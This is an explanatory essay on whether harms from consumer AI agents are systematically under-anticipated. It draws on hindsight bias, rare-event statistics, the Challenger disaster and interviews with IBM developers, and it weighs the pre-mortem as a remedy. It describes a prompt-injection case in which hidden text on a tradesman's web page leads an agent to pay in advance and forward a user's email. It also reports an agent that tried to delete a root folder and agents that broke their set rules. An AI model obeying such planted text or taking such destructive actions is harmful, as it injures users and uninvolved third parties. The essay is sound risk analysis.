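# Are the harms of consumer AI agents under-anticipated? The evidence, and the pre-mortem as a remedy

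## Consumer agents, pre-mortems and what counts as an unanticipated harm

A consumer agent is an AI system that a company or an open-source project offers to ordinary users and that takes actions for them, such as sending email, buying goods or changing files. Suppose a woman asks an agent with access to her email and bank card to find a plumber for a leaking tap. The agent compares several firms' websites. On one of them, somebody has hidden an instruction in white text on a white background for AI assistants to pay in full in advance and attach the customer's recent correspondence as proof of identity. The agent pays £400, forwards a month of her email, including several messages from a neighbour about his divorce, and reports that it has booked the job.

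It is an open question whether the people who build and use consumer AI agents systematically underestimate this kind of harm. One proposed remedy is the pre-mortem, an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. The exercise helps most with harms that someone failed to foresee, so its value depends on how much of the harm from agents is of that kind.

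### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot that read the same web page could at worst have given the woman bad advice, and she would still have had to act on it. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) note in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief, that the same language model can power both a chatbot and an agent. The chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt, while the agent receives a goal, chooses the steps, calls other software and carries information from one task to another. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) makes the same distinction in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which says that agents "sense, decide and act", while today's chatbots mainly generate responses. The CMA therefore expects agents' errors to have more serious consequences, particularly where an agent spends money, changes a contract or interrupts a service.

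Some of these actions are irreversible. The woman can delete a wrong calendar entry, and her bank may return the £400, but she cannot take back a month of email sent to a stranger, and she may not even learn that it was sent.

The agent also reads material that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection, someone places text in a web page, email or file, and an agent that reads it wrongly obeys it as an instruction. This works because the woman's request and the plumber's page both reach the language model as text, and the model has no dependable way to distinguish her instructions from other text. A chatbot that searches the web has the same weakness, but the agent also has access to a bank card.

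The neighbour never chose to use an agent. He saw no warning and had no settings to adjust, and nobody asked him whether the convenience was worth the risk to his privacy.

A developer can reduce all of this by making the agent ask before it pays or sends. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe products ranging from those that pause for approval before each action to those that run whole tasks unsupervised, and they treat the degree of autonomy as a design choice. But approval has limits. The CMA warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to notice errors, although it offers no measurement of this.

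Accounts of how much freedom consumer agents have vary with their date and the products they cover. In March 2026 the CMA found that agents were used mainly in bounded business settings, while consumers met narrow service or shopping agents that asked for confirmation. *The Future of Agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, likewise describes most current agents as handling few steps and needing close supervision. By August, Genasci Smith and colleagues could name seven large companies that had built agents into browsers and apps since early 2025. They also pointed to the rapid spread of OpenClaw, an open-source agent whose makers, they say, designed it without safety or security guardrails.

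The plumber's page is an example of a tail risk, a harm that is improbable in any one use but severe when it happens. The number of cases depends on exposure, which is how many tasks or users face the risk. If the chance is one in a million per task, the woman can reasonably ignore it, but a developer whose product carries out ten million tasks should expect about ten cases. Each becomes an incident, a reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, only if somebody notices and reports it.

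### Four states of a harm before release

If the plumber case became public, people would ask whether the developer had foreseen it, and a yes or no would leave out most of what matters. Sociologists have dealt with a version of this problem since Robert Merton's 1936 article on the unanticipated consequences of social action. The Takshashila Institution's *Differentiating Unintended Consequences From Unanticipated Ones* (2017) discusses the scholar de Zwart's argument that later writers had conflated "unintended" and "unanticipated" and that the two need separate attention. A developer who releases an agent knowing that it will sometimes obey hidden text does not intend the theft of anyone's email but has anticipated it.

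If nobody on the team imagined that a tradesman's web page could contain instructions for an agent, the team needs ideas from more kinds of people. It could get them from outside testers, a study of complaints about rival products, or a pre-mortem. Another team may have listed the attack but judged that almost no page would contain one, or that the losses would be small and refundable. More brainstorming would lengthen that team's list without correcting its bad estimates. To correct them, the team needs to measure the risk, using trials against hostile pages, rates from comparable products, or a staged release, in which the developer opens the product to a small group first and widens access as results come in.

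A harm is under-anticipated if nobody imagined it before release, or if somebody did but rated it too unlikely or too mild. A harm that the team recognised but left alone, because the launch date was near and the fix would have taken a month, is deprioritised. In that case the team's foresight was adequate, but nobody had both the authority and the incentive to delay the release. The remedies are therefore deadlines, a named owner for each risk, liability and the power to block a release.

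The term "unanticipated harm" also excludes accepted harms, which the developer recognised and weighed before deciding to release the product anyway. That decision can be defensible, as it is with cars and kitchen knives. Disputes over an accepted harm are about whether the developer weighed it fairly, and the remedies are disclosure, compensation and sometimes regulation, especially when the loss falls on a third party like the neighbour.

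These states overlap more than their definitions suggest. Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, lists Merton's sources of unanticipated outcomes. Two of them, ignorance and error, correspond roughly to harms that nobody imagined and harms that somebody misjudged. Another is the "imperious immediacy of interests", a want so pressing that the person acting does not consider other effects. A launch date can create such a want, and the team may then fail to look for harms, write down a comfortably low probability, or postpone fixing a danger it clearly sees. The harm is under-anticipated in the first two cases, but a workshop on imagining harms will not fix that while the deadline stands.

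People inside one company can also differ in what they anticipated. An engineer may have described the hidden-text attack in a memo that the manager who approved the launch never read. Developers and users differ even more often: the developer may have accepted a risk that the woman with the leaking tap had never heard of. Anyone who claims that a harm was under-anticipated therefore has to say who failed to anticipate it, and needs better evidence than those people's own later account, since a company may have reason to call a harm unforeseeable when it faces a lawsuit, or to claim that it had weighed the risk when it wants to look competent.

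### What would show a systematic error

A single unexpected harm does not show that developers systematically underestimate harm. Even forecasters who are right on average will see some harms they called unlikely, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Developers are biased only if they underestimate harm more than they overestimate it across many products.

Suppose the developers of forty consumer agents had together listed 200 possible harms before release and given each a one-in-twenty chance of occurring within a year. About ten should occur. If ten did, the forecasts would have been sound, even though newspapers could report each one as a harm that a developer had dismissed as improbable. If thirty occurred, spread over many of the products, that would suggest that developers underestimate the likelihood of harms, while only two would suggest that they overestimate it. If all thirty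 came from one firm, they would mostly be evidence about that firm. Severity can be checked the same way, by comparing actual losses with the losses developers had expected.

Harms that nobody imagined do not fit this scheme, because nobody gave them a probability. Researchers can count the harms that occurred but were missing from the lists. That count can only suggest that harms were under-anticipated, since no team records the harms it was right to leave out. A fair test has to weigh the omissions against the harms that developers feared but that never occurred.

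When a feared harm never occurs, the fear may have been groundless, or the developer may have responded to it by adding a confirmation step that prevented the harm. No incident is recorded in either case, so telling them apart requires knowing what precautions the developer took and, ideally, what happened with a similar product that lacked them.

Settling the question would therefore require predictions dated before release and outcomes for all the predicted harms, not just the ones that made the news. It would also require a count of the tasks the agents performed, because thirty harms in a thousand tasks would support a different conclusion from thirty in a billion.

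### Hindsight bias and the selection of incidents

Without dated predictions, an investigator who already knows how things turned out has to reconstruct what people could have known beforehand. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the bias as a tendency to judge an event more predictable once its outcome is known than it seemed beforehand. In the paper's example, a voter in August 2008 gives Barack Obama a 60 per cent chance of winning the presidency and, after his victory, concludes that the chance had been at least 80 per cent.

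*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiment. Students in Israel read accounts of about 150 words of a historical event or a clinical case, each with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account, while the others also read a final sentence stating which outcome had occurred. For most of them, that sentence was false. Everyone then estimated the probability of each outcome. For a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, readers of the account alone gave a British victory 33.8 per cent on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Estimates for the stated outcome were higher in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

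Two of the experiment's findings are relevant to rare harms. Believing that an outcome had happened raised readers' estimates of its odds, and the proportional increase was larger for outcomes that uninformed readers had thought less likely. Belief about the outcome also affected which facts readers thought mattered. Those who thought the British had won found it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while those who thought the British had lost found it much less relevant. An engineer's old memo about hidden text could likewise seem more important after an incident, even though it had been one of hundreds beforehand.

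Fischhoff allowed that some of the shift might be legitimate, since an outcome can teach people something about how the world works. The first theft by hidden text, for example, shows that such thefts are possible. But his further experiments suggested that this was not the full explanation, because people overestimated both what they would have known without the outcome and what others had known. The size of the effect is less certain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work, two of which failed. The third, from 2021, succeeded with 890 participants, repeating the experiment in which people try to answer as though they did not know the outcome. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 scholarly works on the bias, so the evidence that it exists does not rest on a single paper, but the 10.8-point figure should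 not be applied to judgments about AI agents.

Hindsight bias can make a developer's failure to anticipate a harm look larger or smaller than it was. Critics looking back at an incident tend to think that any competent team would have rated the harm higher, which exaggerates the error. The developers may sincerely but wrongly remember having expected the harm, which hides the error. Interviews held after the event are open to both distortions.

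Collections of incidents are flawed in a different way because they include only the harms that weren't prevented. If a team foresees and blocks 90 of 100 possible harms, and the ten it didn't foresee all occur, a database will contain only those ten. A reader who knew only the database would conclude that the team foresaw nothing.

Rising incident totals are hard to interpret for a related reason. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed reports in the public AI Incident Database and took the surge in incidents as a sign that current prevention may be falling short. It also attributes the surge to wider use of AI. If use grew tenfold while incidents grew threefold, incidents per use would have fallen by 70 per cent, and prevention might be improving. The reports are still useful for learning how harm comes about, which was CSET's main purpose in analysing them, but they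 are not enough on their own to judge how well anyone predicted it.

The same collections can understate the amount of harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an agent that favours products that earn the platform a commission, so its user pays more. The user cannot see this unless the company discloses it, so she will not report it. A database can therefore contain too few harms overall and still overrepresent unforeseen ones.

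### The origin of the pre-mortem

A pre-mortem makes deliberate use of hindsight by asking a team to imagine that its project has failed and to explain why. It draws on a 1989 study of "prospective hindsight" by the psychologists Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, in which people explained a future event as though it had already happened. The psychologist Gary Klein turned the idea into an exercise for project teams and popularised it in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. He had already been using it for some years; McDermott (2023), a former employee, recalls Klein running the exercise at a kickoff meeting about two decades earlier. When an ordinary review asks what could go wrong, a loyal team member can honestly answer that nothing much will. A pre-mortem takes failure as given, so the team doesn't have to argue about whether it is likely, and members are expected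 to name weaknesses, which might otherwise have looked disloyal. The 1989 study supports the exercise less strongly than Klein's article suggested. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study found that people who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it, but it did not assess whether those reasons were good. Klein reported a gain in the ability to identify reasons correctly. The exercise also produces causes without probabilities, because participants treat the failure as certain. It is therefore better suited to finding harms that nobody had imagined than to correcting the estimate for a harm already on the list.

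## Why rare harms may be given too little weight

Suppose the woman with the leaking tap had given her agent several hundred jobs before it reached the plumber's page, and all of them had gone well. Those jobs would be her evidence that the agent was safe, but they would reveal almost nothing about a harm that occurs once in a million tasks. Theories from psychology, statistics, sociology and economics suggest that users like her, and developers, will give such harms too little weight. Each theory has a weakness, and some of the same research suggests that people can also fear rare harms too much.

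### Learning by experience and learning by description

Whether people give a rare risk too much or too little weight seems to depend on how they learn about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and their odds on a screen. The others saw only two buttons, pressed each as often as they liked to see what it paid, and then picked one to play for real money.

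In one problem the choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. Across six such problems the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction one would expect if experience had led people to give the rare outcome too little weight. The choices of those who read the odds fitted prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, which holds that people who know the odds choose as though small probabilities were larger than they are.

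Small samples explain much of the gap. The typical student pressed the buttons 15 times per problem, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all twelve students who saw that loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent results also counted for more than early ones, and a rare loss is seldom among the most recent. The payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75 per cent of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59 per cent.

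An agent's user is much like the students with the buttons, because she judges mainly by how her own tasks have gone. A developer's safety team relies more on descriptions, such as lists of attacks, researchers' reports and failure rates from tests, so the same findings suggest that it might overrate a rare harm. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar split over vaccination. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common vaccine. Doctors know the figure too, but they have also vaccinated many children and hardly ever seen a seizure. A product manager who has watched thousands of smooth demonstrations may likewise worry less about rare harms than a security engineer does.

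It is uncertain how far these results apply to consumer agents. The rare outcomes in the experiment had a chance of between 2.5 and 20 per cent, and each point was worth two cents. A harm that occurs in one task in 100,000 is at least 2,500 times rarer than anything the students faced. Researchers also disagree about why people give rare outcomes too little weight. According to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013), Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people had simply not seen the rare outcomes often enough. Barron and Ursino hold that this is not the whole explanation. If Fox and Hadar are right, publishing how often harms occur across all users' tasks should largely correct users' judgment. It would help less if people discount rare outcomes even after seeing them as often as the odds predict.

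People who read about a risk don't always overrate it, either. *Behavioral Economics for Human-in-the-loop Control Systems Design* (Protte, Fahr and Quevedo, 2020) reviews research in which people usually overestimate small probabilities but round the very smallest down to zero to avoid thinking about them. In the paper's own experiment, where people piloted a surveillance drone under risk and saw the result of each decision immediately, many flew too much and many others too little.

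People tend to fear vivid harms too much. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall examples. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimated deaths from quieter ones such as diabetes. Users might therefore worry too little about theft by hidden text until one case becomes notorious, and too much afterwards. An agent that quietly steers its user towards products that pay a commission may never cause much alarm.

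### What a clean test record can show

Even people who reason perfectly can miss a rare harm if their sample is small. Suppose an agent does serious harm in one of every 100,000 tasks, and its developer tries it on 20,000 tasks before release. The expected number of harms in the test is 0.2. If the tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. Once users are running 10 million tasks a week, the same agent will cause about 100 serious harms a week.

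Someone who gives the agent 20 tasks a day gives it 7,300 a year, and her chance of meeting at least one harm in that time is 1 − e^(−0.073), or about 7 per cent. About 93 per cent of such users will finish the year without meeting one and conclude that the agent is safe. It would take about 71,000 people using the agent at that rate to produce the 10 million weekly tasks, and together they would suffer some 5,200 harms a year.

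If none of n patients has suffered a complication, one can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is at most about 3/n. The statistician James Hanley set out this rule of thumb in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) urged surgeons to use it. If each patient has a risk p, the chance that all n escape the complication is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance equal to 5 per cent gives the highest risk still reasonably compatible with the clean record, which is close to 3/n when n is above 30. The paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through a major blood vessel injury. The highest risk compatible with the results ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

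For the agent with 20,000 clean test tasks, the upper limit is 15 in 100,000, which is 15 times the true rate. A developer who used that limit would have allowed for up to 1,500 harms a week, which is not an optimistic estimate. The mistake is to assume that an agent that caused no harm in testing carries no risk. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 test tasks without any harm.

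But the 3/n rule can exaggerate danger. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) use the example of a new contrast dye, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old dye caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule puts the upper limit at 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old dye's risk. A doctor might instead start by assuming that the new dye is probably about as risky as the old one and very unlikely to be more than five times worse. After 167 clean cases, that doctor's best estimate falls to 0.022 per cent, with an upper limit of 0.11 per cent. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state everything they believe about a risk and should not give a deliberately high figure as a precaution. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating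 safety signals* reports that guidance in drug regulation favours the rule for side effects discovered only after a medicine is on sale, which can make them look more common than they are.

A developer with good records from a similar agent could follow the doctor's example. But when a test finds no harm, the estimate depends heavily on the starting belief, so a team that starts out too optimistic will probably remain so. Both methods also require test tasks that resemble real ones, and no test before release can include the hostile pages that people write afterwards.

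The problem of scale may have a partial solution. An ordinary safety test takes one response to each query, but a query that gets a harmless response once may produce a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated each query's probability of producing a harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so they fitted a line to the ten highest, on a suitable scale, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

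The direction of the remaining errors also matters, because an underestimate gives a developer false confidence. In forecasts of the most dangerous query, the method's estimates were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated deployment queries from the same source, so the method can help a developer foresee the effects of receiving far more requests of the same kinds, but not the effects of users or attackers changing their behaviour.

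### How success lowers standards

The space shuttle had flown 24 missions without a fatal failure before Challenger was lost in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record could not show which estimate was right, because even if the engineers were correct, the first 24 flights had a 79 per cent chance of all succeeding.

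NASA did have other evidence. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, on several earlier flights, although the design allowed for no erosion. In one test, a ring failed only when engineers cut it three times as deep as the worst erosion they were considering, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, because the crack shows that the design has already failed. He found that the standards for the main engines had loosened in a similar way. Aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA counted only a complete fracture, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

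The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. When people repeatedly see a departure from what they expected and nothing terrible follows, they come to treat it as normal. Her *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not seem alarming at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents happened in such unusual circumstances that nobody expected them to recur, while others happened so often that they seemed to be part of how the machine worked. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers added a heat-resistant putty, and each safe return seemed to confirm that their fixes had worked.

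NASA's structure made the belief hard to change because senior reviewers relied on the project groups' own analysis. A judgment that the erosion was tolerable passed upwards and became the basis for the next judgment. Schedule pressure also discouraged long investigations of problems that the shuttle appeared to survive. This pressure mattered most when the evidence was ambiguous, since NASA did halt flights when engineers found what they regarded as a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct.

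Feynman compared the reliance on past flights to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagreed, and Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her conclusion that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". In her view, the engineering analysis and the safe flights had convinced people that the risk was acceptable. This disagreement affects the remedy, because people who take a risk need someone with the power to stop them whether or not they know they are gambling, but those who sincerely believe the risk is small also need someone outside the project to judge the evidence afresh. The loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later gives Vaughan's case some support, since NASA had again grown used to a recurring fault, this time foam debris striking the vehicle.

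In 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes Rehberger's argument that companies let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions, see that it usually goes well, and then relax or skip human review. He argues that they take the lack of a successful attack as proof of good security. Willison, writing that December, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until a headline case caused real economic harm.

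A period without serious harm may be even less reassuring for an agent than it was for the shuttle. Erosion did not depend on the value of the cargo, but thieves may not target agents until enough agents have access to bank accounts. The rate of harm could then jump without any change to the software.

Still, Rehberger's argument is an analogy, and the passage that Willison quotes gives neither the number of companies that have relaxed their safeguards nor their reasons. A developer that removes an approval step after measuring a fall in errors may have learned that the step is no longer needed. Vaughan's two cases both ended in disaster, but commissions of inquiry do not investigate organisations that drop an excessive precaution and come to no harm, so nobody knows how often relaxing a rule is the right decision. A popular agent also yields far more data than the shuttle did. It may carry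 out tens of thousands of tasks in an hour, including near misses such as a payment that the user cancelled at the last moment, and the developer can learn from these if it records and reviews them.

### Plans, rivals and outsiders

A team may also overlook harm because it is thinking about its own plan. Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took about 55. The usual explanation is that planners imagine the steps ahead and neglect the record of comparable projects. A team designing an agent to book a plumber will picture the steps of searching, comparing prices and paying, which don't include coming across a page with hidden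 instructions. The fallacy can also lead to harm indirectly, because a team whose early stages overrun may save time by cutting short the safety tests at the end.

However, people's predictions of when they will finish a thesis are a poor guide to how they judge the chance of stolen email. Buehler and colleagues also found that people did not underestimate how long others would take. If the same holds for harm, the bias would affect the team building the agent much more than an independent safety group with no plan of its own to defend.

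Competition can produce overoptimistic releases even if no developer is biased. Suppose that a harm occurs in 10 of every million tasks, and that five developers estimate the rate at 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Their average is exactly right. If each releases its agent only when its estimate is below 8, the two with the lowest estimates release first. They expect an average of 5.5 harms per million tasks, but their customers suffer 10. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a closely related problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several parties can act alone, the one that most overrates the benefits is the most likely to act.

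Real overconfidence would make this effect worse, and Protte and colleagues cite experiments in which entrepreneurs who overrated their chances entered markets too soon. But the effect shrinks if developers share test methods, since their estimates will then differ less. A developer can also ask why its rivals are holding back and revise its own estimate. Developers that wait can learn from the first product's mistakes, and if a later, more cautious product wins most of the customers, most of the exposure will come from that product.

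Some of the harm from an early release falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Suppose an agent leaks the private messages of 100 such people a week, like the neighbour in the plumber case, and each leak does £2,000 of damage, for a total of £200,000. If only one victim in twenty traces the leak and recovers the loss, the developer pays £10,000. A safeguard that stopped every leak but cost the developer £50,000 a week in lost business would then save society more than it cost, but the developer would lose money by adopting it.

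The developer in this example may have forecast all 100 leaks correctly, in which case it has accepted the harm or deprioritised it. But poor incentives can also lead to poor foresight, because companies learn about harms partly from complaints. The neighbour cannot complain about a leak he has never heard of, so the developer hears little about this kind of harm and may come to think it is rare.

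Liability and reputation can have the opposite effect. If each leak that came to light cost the developer £60,000 in damages, legal fees and lost customers, five such leaks a week would cost it £300,000, more than the victims' combined losses. The developer would then have reason to spend too much on prevention or to withhold a useful feature. The harm from that caution is harder to see, because people who never received the feature have no loss to sue over. A large company with a valuable name has more reason to be careful than a start-up with few assets or a volunteer project that anyone can copy, so developers are unlikely to all have the same bias.

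### Merton's causes and the Collingridge dilemma

Robert Merton's 1936 article anticipated several of these arguments. One error he described is assuming that an action that has worked before will keep working. Because habits usually succeed, people stop examining them and fail to notice when conditions have changed. This is similar to what Vaughan later described at NASA, and to the situation of a user whose agent has never failed.

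Merton is more forgiving of ignorance. He pointed out that finding things out takes time and effort, and that someone who tried to foresee every consequence would never act. Some harms therefore go unanticipated for a good reason, because looking for them would have taken more effort than it was likely to be worth. How much effort is worthwhile depends on what might go wrong, which is hard to judge for a harm nobody has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide possible catastrophes from advanced AI into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Their remedy is to have one group write detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. They expect this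 to reveal neglected dangers and also to calm exaggerated fears, since an implausible story looks weaker once someone has to put a probability on it. They support this with a mathematical model of catastrophes, so whether underwriters could price the smaller harms of a consumer agent remains to be shown.

Merton's list also includes basic values, meaning commitments so strong that people act on them without considering other possible consequences. For instance, developers committed to giving users complete control might reject a confirmation step as an insult to users without asking whom it would protect. The last item is the self-defeating prediction, a public forecast that changes behaviour and so prevents the outcome it predicted.

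Each of these causes can make results better or worse than expected. Ignorance can hide benefits as well as harms, and a habit of caution can outlast the danger that justified it. Merton's explanation of why actions have surprising results does not by itself show that the surprises from consumer agents are mostly bad.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. For example, a developer might let its agent read a customer's whole mailbox because no harm is yet apparent. Two years later, other companies may have built services that rely on that access, and restricting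 it would break those services.

This account explains why early knowledge is poor, but a person who knows little can still be suitably unsure. The dilemma leads to underestimation only if people treat a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. It can also lead to the opposite mistake, when a regulator imposes strict limits early against harms that would never have occurred. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct. Software has an advantage here because a developer can widen access gradually and change a hosted agent overnight. The developer has much less control over an open-source agent that thousands of people have copied to their own machines.

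## How developers and users judge the risks of agents

If developers are prone to the errors described above, their accounts of their own products should show signs of them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom worked on agents that people use directly. The agents most often handled customer support, information technology or internal corporate services.

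### What developers at IBM worried about

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire, in which they described their product, chose the three principles that concerned them most from a list that included privacy, fairness and accountability, and rated how relevant a set of related risks was to the product. The risks came from an existing catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas.

An interview of about an hour followed. For each chosen principle, the developer recalled a recent team discussion about a related risk. The developer then ranked five risks by how important they were to address, and explained the order. The researchers had drawn these five at random from those the developer had rated relevant. Finally, in a bow-tie exercise, the developer put one risk that the team had already tried to reduce at the centre of a diagram, with its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the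 team's safeguards against each.

Nineteen of the 35 raised inaccuracy, especially the way one mistake leads to others over a long task. Sixteen worried that nobody could explain or trace what the agent had done. Fourteen worried that it would leak company secrets or personal data, and ten that it would open connected systems to attack or damage them itself. Eight thought the agent might break the rules they had set for it, and one said such constraints "are not really constraints". Some of these worries came from experience. A security team had caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Another developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted protection against prompt injection at every step.

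The developers had already seen a list of risks in the questionnaire, so the interviews do not measure how many they would have thought of unaided. But the catalogue did not fully cover three of the ten risks they raised, so they evidently knew things about agents that its compilers had not yet written down. Those three risks were rule-breaking, compounding errors and compounding delays.

They said much less about job losses and users' privacy, although both were among the public's main concerns about AI in an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. Lee and colleagues suggest that the teams' methods for identifying risks were built around the product, so harms to society at large rarely came up. They do not conclude that the developers were unaware of these harms. Fourteen developers did mention leaks, but mainly of company files and customers' data, which a client would complain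 about. These teams seem most likely to have missed harms to people who are neither clients nor customers, such as the neighbour in the plumber case.

### Why known risks went unaddressed

When the developers explained their rankings, 14 considered whether a risk would make the agent work badly, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how serious a failure would be after launch, 11 whether it could bring legal penalties, and nine whether it mattered to clients or to current business goals. These criteria often protect users too. One developer, whose agent answered questions about credit cards, would not tolerate invented answers because they could cost customers a lot of money. But developers had little reason to prioritize a harm that did not threaten the product. Another developer put off dealing with the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because that work belonged much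 later on the product's road map.

The obstacles to fixing a known risk were mostly organisational. Twenty-two developers mentioned the engineering work, which continues after release because safeguards must be updated as new attacks appear. Fifteen described risks in another team's component or outside what they saw as their job. Twelve said safeguards made the agent less useful, ten said other business priorities came first, and nine said they were short of time. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the colleagues maintaining it did not consider a priority, so the team had to look for a workaround.

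For the most part, these developers had recognised the harms and ranked them by their effect on the product, which is closer to deprioritising a harm than to failing to imagine it. A pre-mortem might have added the neighbour to their lists, but it would not have fixed the flaw in the other team's tool.

Some evidence does suggest that developers estimate risks poorly. Fourteen developers judged risks partly by their confidence in the system, and they tended to give a risk lower priority if they thought the system already handled it. One was no longer very worried that the agent would call its software tools wrongly, because agents "don't hallucinate anymore, especially with the larger models". That may have been true of the product, but ten developers said they lacked good ways to measure such risks. If a team's confidence is misplaced, it has under-anticipated the harm, even if it recorded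 the harm as known and deferred. But uncertainty sometimes made developers more careful. One ranked leaks of company data high because nobody fully understood how to stop them.

All the participants came from one company, which had an AI ethics board, and they worked largely on products for businesses. Lee and colleagues also recruited only developers who had already worked on the risks of agents, so the group was probably more aware of those risks than most developers. A start-up that sells an agent to the public may have nobody with that experience. The counts show only who brought up a subject in an open conversation, so the 16 developers who did not mention inaccuracy may still have worried about it. The researchers did not compare the rankings with what later went wrong, so the study does not show whether the developers judged the risks correctly.

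### What 272 experts feared most

A developer considers the risks of one product, but for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in 37 countries about the risks of AI as a whole. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

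The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and for most questions they rated only the kinds they knew about. For each of these, they estimated the probability of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

On the assumption that organisations and governments add no new safeguards, three kinds of risk tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or hacking; competition that pushes developers and states to release unsafe systems; and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44, so the order within the top five means little. The average probability of catastrophe for these five ranged from 12.8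 per cent for false information to 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities.

The experts agreed more about who was exposed to harm than about how bad it would be. They rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as agreed if more than 60 per cent of experts chose the median answer and at least 90 per cent came within a point of it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14 per cent where it was "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues did not apply the standard to severity, but the experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns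 from the full list, only 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice.

Overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to everyday trouble with consumer agents, ranked eighth among those concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may have seemed more salient, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale did not capture. The scale was also too coarse for this purpose. The leaks in the earlier example, at £200,000 a week, would cost the victims about £10 million a year, yet reach only the middle level, which covered losses of $1 million to $100 million. The study is therefore weak evidence of whether experts expect too much or too little harm from agents that do everyday tasks such as booking plumbers.

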